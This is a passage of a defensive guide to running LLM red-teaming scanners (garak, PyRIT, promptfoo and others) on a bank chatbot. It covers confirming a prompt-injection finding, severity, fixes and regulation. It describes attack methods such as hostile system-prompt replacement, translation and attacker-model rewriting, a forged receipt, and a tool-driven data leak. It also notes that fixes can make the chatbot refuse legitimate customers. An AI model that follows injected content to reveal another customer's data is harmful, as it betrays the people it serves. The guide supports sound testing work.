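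A large number of hits from an agent can be misleading because, as He and colleagues explain, an attacker rewarded only for success may keep returning to one approach that works. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. When He and colleagues also rewarded their attacking model for variety and trained a defence on what it produced, the defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% in their own tests. The bank should group an agent's hits by technique before counting them, since 500 hits may come from one flaw.

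Agents also make scans harder to repeat. A new run varies even more than a PyRIT dialogue, because the agent may also choose different kinds of attack, use its attempts on different goals or stop earlier. Developers can still resend a saved attack, which supports Dreadnode's claim that its findings can be reproduced.

Developers who use an agent to compare two chatbots should keep its version, its goals and the number of attempts per goal the same for both. They should run it several times on each chatbot and compare the share of goals it reaches. With 68 goals and a success rate near 60%, two single runs could easily differ by up to 16 percentage points by chance, if the goals are independent and the runs are not paired. An agent is therefore more useful for finding new attacks than for measuring small changes, and developers can add the attacks that a person confirms to the changing suite.

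## Using scanner results in an organisation's security programme

When a scan finds a working attack, somebody has to decide how serious it is and who will fix it. Suppose the bank runs its full scan before a release, and two of the first 1,000 replies, both to the same prompt, list another customer's recent payments. The test system contains only invented customers, so no real data has leaked, but the live chatbot may have the same flaw.

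### Confirming the finding

The security team resends the prompt from garak's report 100 times with the same settings. Three of the new replies list payments.

Someone must then check whether the payments came from the test system's records, because a language model can also make up a convincing list. Zhou recommends filling test systems with fictitious names and record numbers, and flagging any that appear where they shouldn't. If every fictitious payment has a unique reference, finding one of customer B's references in customer A's conversation is good evidence of a leak. The log of the account-lookup tool can show how it happened. In this case, the chatbot requested customer B's account and the tool returned it. If the references had matched no payment in the records, the chatbot would have made them up, which is a less serious fault with a different fix.

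Whether some hits count as failures depends on how the bank interprets its own rules. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* suggests asking the people who understand the risk, such as public relations staff about brand damage. The bank's compliance staff could decide whether "many people your age hold index funds" is investment advice. The developers can then add the ruling to promptfoo's grader as an example, so that the grader applies it in later scans.

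### Why the attack success rate doesn't measure severity

The ASR gives every hit the same weight. Suppose these are the hits in 1,000 replies from the live chatbot and the new one:

| | Live chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rude replies | 80 | 40 |
| Replies with another customer's data | 0 | 2 |
| ASR | 8% | 4.2% |

The bank should worry more about the new chatbot, even though the attack success rate (ASR) has almost halved. A leak harms a customer who did nothing, whereas a rude reply usually reaches only the person who provoked it. The low rate also gives little protection. If the prompt works 3% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has about a 95% chance of getting somebody's data.

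Severity also depends on what the application can do. The same prompt could have very different results on four versions of the chatbot:

| What the chatbot can do | Likely result of the attack | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bank's public web pages | A made-up list of payments | Low |
| Look up only the logged-in customer's account | The attacker's own payments | Low |
| Look up any account | Another customer's payments | Critical |
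| Look up any account and send money | Theft | Critical, and a reason to take the live version offline |

The team has to check the real system's permissions before it assigns a rating. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that roles and permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated. A model that agrees to act as an administrator in such a test hasn't necessarily gained administrator access.

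### Fixing it and closing the finding

The finding needs a named owner. Here that should be somebody on the team that runs the account-lookup tool, because the tool returned data that the customer had no right to see. The bank has four kinds of fix to choose from:

| Fix | Effect on this leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule to the system prompt | Probably makes it rarer | Another wording may still work |
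| Filter out replies that contain another customer's data | Stops the leaks it recognises | Misses data in a disguised form |
| Restrict the tool to accounts the customer may see | Removes the chatbot's access to the data | Needs correct rules for joint accounts and similar cases |
| Replace the model | May resist the attack better | Can change every other reply too |

Restricting the tool is the best fix because it works even when the attack succeeds against the model. The team can add a prompt rule as a second layer of defence.

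Next, the team checks that the fix works. Sending the original prompt another 100 times without a leak is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Testing the tool directly is more reliable. The team logs in as customer A, requests customer B's account and checks that the tool refuses.

The team should also test variants of the attack, which might use different wording, another language or an uploaded receipt. It could write 20, give ten to the developers and hold back the rest. If the fix stops the first ten but four of the others still work, the developers have probably blocked particular phrases without removing the flaw. The team can then add the original attack and its variants to the regression suite. Zhou recommends separating the roles of developers, independent testers and subject experts, so whoever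 wrote the fix should not close the finding.

The bank may decide not to fix everything. OWASP's *AI security testing* includes a step for calculating the risk that remains after a fix. If the bank accepts the remaining rude replies, it should record who accepted them, why, for which version, and when to review the decision. It should also list events that would reopen the finding, such as letting the chatbot post publicly on social media. The team should keep running the tests so that it notices if rude replies become more common.

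### Checking for refused customers

A chatbot that refuses every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Fixes can make a chatbot refuse more legitimate requests, so the team needs a second set of prompts containing legitimate requests that resemble attacks. For this leak, the set could include questions from joint account holders, people with power of attorney and customers who don't recognise the sender of a payment.

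Suppose the team adds a prompt rule against discussing other people's accounts, then sends the chatbot the same 100 legitimate requests before and after the change. Refusals rise from three to 15, with 13 requests newly refused and one newly answered. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 200 customers a day ask questions like these, the chatbot would refuse about 24 more of them each day. The team could narrow the rule or remove it, since the restriction on the tool already protects the data.

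Red Hat's garak-based risk assessment has no measure of this kind. It mainly reports the number of attempts, the numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and the attack success rate (ASR). A sample policy in the documentation, written for an invented bank, shows how this could cause trouble. One category of unwanted content covers customers who report suspected fraud, and another includes customers who ask for help with missed payments. A bank might want its staff to handle both, but a chatbot that refused to help with either would get the best score.

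Red Hat's judge has a separate "alternative" category for replies that redirect the user. According to the documentation, a prompt counts as safe only if every reply was a rejection, so even a helpful redirection might not count as safe. Zhou's framework is better suited to customer service because it accepts a refusal, a safe redirection or an alternative that follows the policy.

### Red Hat's and NVIDIA's packaged scanners

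Large organisations often want to run scans from a shared platform. After acquiring Chatterbox Labs, Red Hat built a test harness around garak and released it in Red Hat AI 3.4 as a technology preview, an unsupported early version. The harness generates attack prompts from descriptions of unwanted content, runs the scan and stores the results. By default, it generates 30 prompts from each category, so the eight standard categories would give about 240.

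The harness tries five strategies in order, and each one gets only the prompts that the earlier ones failed to turn into successful attacks. Here is an invented example with 100 prompts, which combines the two strategies that use hostile system prompts:

| Strategy | Prompts tried | Successful | ASR so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt unchanged | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Replace the system prompt with a hostile one | 90 | 20 | 30% |
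| Translate the prompt, by default into Chinese | 70 | 5 | 35% |
| Let an attacker model rewrite the prompt repeatedly | 65 | 26 | 61% |

The final ASR is the share of prompts that worked under any strategy, so it isn't comparable with garak's usual ASR, which is a share of replies. The strategies' results aren't directly comparable with each other either, because the attacker model gets only the hardest prompts. A customer of the bank can't normally replace the system prompt, so successes with that strategy are better evidence about the bare model than about the finished chatbot.

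By September 2026, Red Hat had made EvalHub, the service that runs these jobs, generally available in version 3.5. The announcement also describes garak scores for models in Red Hat's catalogue. These scores can help the bank choose which models to try, but they don't cover the bank's system prompt, filters or tools. Red Hat's *Technology Preview features* lists a graphical interface for starting garak scans and other evaluations without the command line.

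NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor changes less about the scan itself. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes it as an early-access product powered by garak. Developers save a description of the target and a scan configuration, then run the scan and get garak's usual three report files. The platform records each configuration's creation and last-update times, which helps with baselines. But the service calls a copy of garak that developers install separately, so a saved configuration doesn't pin the scanner's version.

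NeMo Auditor has a `lite` setting that runs only the fast variants of probes, and it is on by default, according to NVIDIA's reference for the service. If the bank moved from the command line to NeMo Auditor without checking this setting, it might compare a full scan with a smaller one.

Both products make it easier for many teams to run scans and find old results, but the detector still makes errors, replies still vary randomly, and somebody still has to read the hits.

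### Dividing the work with human red teams

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a test into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what each phase covered in the draft released for comment in July. Scanners can help with most phases, but the work they can do alone is mainly in exploitation and in retesting after a fix. For the bank, the division could look like this:

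| Phase | What a scanner can do | What people need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate the number of requests | Agree on targets, limits and when to stop |
| Reconnaissance | Send questions that help identify the model | Work out what the answers reveal about its defences |
| Attack surface mapping | Check the inputs that somebody has listed | Find the inputs that nobody listed |
| Exploitation | Try thousands of known attacks | Invent attacks that exploit the bank's own procedures |
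| Persistence | Repeat a scripted attack in a new session | Look for ways to corrupt the chatbot's memory or tools |
| Impact assessment | Collect replies and tool logs | Decide who could suffer harm and how badly |
| Reporting | Calculate the ASR and detector error rates | Explain the findings to managers and engineers |
| Remediation | Run the attacks again | Choose the fix and accept any remaining risk |

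It makes sense to scan before the red team arrives, so that its members don't spend expensive days rediscovering public jailbreaks. The scan can also give them leads. For example, if a role-play prompt gets the chatbot to reveal the names of its tools, a tester might use those names in a forged receipt that tells the chatbot to look up another account. A scanner that runs each probe separately would probably not connect the two steps.

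The organisation should also feed what it learns back into the scanner. NeuralTrust says the draft manual calls for testers to turn successful attacks into regression tests and to pair each confirmed exploit with a way of detecting it. After the payments leak, the bank could set an alert for whenever the chatbot requests an account that the logged-in customer is not authorised to see. The alert would also catch attempts that use a completely different prompt.

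Red teaming continues after release. The official guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has separate sections on testing before and after release.

### What a mapping to OWASP's list shows an auditor

Scanners often group their results by the risks in OWASP's Top 10, the third edition of which came out on 4 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three risks are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an application more power to act than it needs. The other seven include weaknesses in the software supply chain, poisoned training data, false information and unsafe handling of the model's output.

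If a scan report shows results under a risk heading, an auditor can conclude that the team ran at least one test that somebody had assigned to that risk, but not that the test suited the application. Suppose the bank's report shows a 100% pass rate for sensitive information disclosure. All the prompts might have asked the model to recite text from its training data, without any attempt to make it reveal another customer's payments.

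Sending prompts is also a poor way to test for some of the ten risks, such as supply chain risks. The chatbot could answer every attack prompt correctly while a malicious component in its software copied its conversations to an attacker. The auditor would need other evidence, such as an inventory of the software and its sources.

Grouping is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* gives the example of 47 failures, most of them prompt injections, in which case a team might add one defence before reading every reply. But a tag describes what the test tried to do, which may differ from the underlying flaw. The bank's payments leak might be tagged as prompt injection or information disclosure, but its cause, a tool with too much access, fits better under excessive agency.

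The report should also state which edition of the list it uses, because a table that shows only "LLM03" could refer to the supply chain, which is third in the 2025 edition, or excessive agency, which is third in the 2026 edition. Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation for another testing tool, uses the 2025 edition.

Passing tests under all ten headings doesn't earn the bank a certificate. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the list doesn't impose rules or certification requirements.

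### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires only a few companies to conduct and document adversarial testing. They are the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. If the model behind the bank's chatbot is in this class, the duty would fall on the model's provider, not on the bank for using it.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them and protect them against attacks. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the EU has postponed these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The date for systems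 that are part of certain regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that answers questions about lost cards would not normally fall under it, but one that assessed loan applicants probably would. The bank should therefore recheck its legal position whenever it gives the chatbot a new task.

US guidance from NIST is voluntary. Its 2024 profile for generative AI suggests red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection. In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft of newer guidance, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. A summary in the National Law Review says organisations should include adversarial inputs in their risk assessments and assign a human owner for an AI system's actions. The underlying framework is also voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's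 *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. NIST was still collecting technical comments in working sessions in April and May 2026. NCCoE's web page for those sessions, *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

#### Scanner logs as evidence

Scanner logs can support a legal or security audit, but they aren't enough on their own. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation that includes test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A garak report could supply the log. The bank would have to add the chatbot's exact configuration, the reason for choosing those tests, the detector's error rates, the decisions about each finding and the signatures. Storing a hash of the log separately would help show that nobody had edited it later.

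Red Hat claims that EvalHub can "generate the certifications industry regulators require", but its announcement doesn't name a regulator or a certificate. Lagonsin (2026), in *Red Hat AI 3.5 expands AI safety and observability tools*, describes the feature as auditable compliance reporting, which software can more plausibly produce. An auditor or regulator still has to decide whether the tests were adequate.

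### Evidence that scanning helps

Published evidence that scanning prevents incidents is scarce. Microsoft and NVIDIA have documented their own use of PyRIT and garak, but those accounts don't compare the number of security incidents with and without scanning. Red Hat's descriptions of its garak harness don't include customer results.

Such a comparison would be difficult because known incidents are rare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place on OWASP's list despite relatively few recorded incidents. Suppose 2% of companies with chatbots had a serious incident each year and scanning halved that rate. A study would need about 2,300 companies that scan and 2,300 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

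The bank can more easily measure whether scanning is worth its staff's time. It could record how each confirmed flaw was found and how long people spent finding it. If staff spent 60 hours reading scan results and confirmed four serious flaws, each flaw would have taken 15 hours. If a red team then found five more in 160 hours, each would have taken 32 hours. Because the scan had already found the easier flaws, this difference wouldn't mean the red team was half as useful. A better reason to reduce scanning would be a year in which the scans found no serious flaws before release while customers or red teamers kept finding them.
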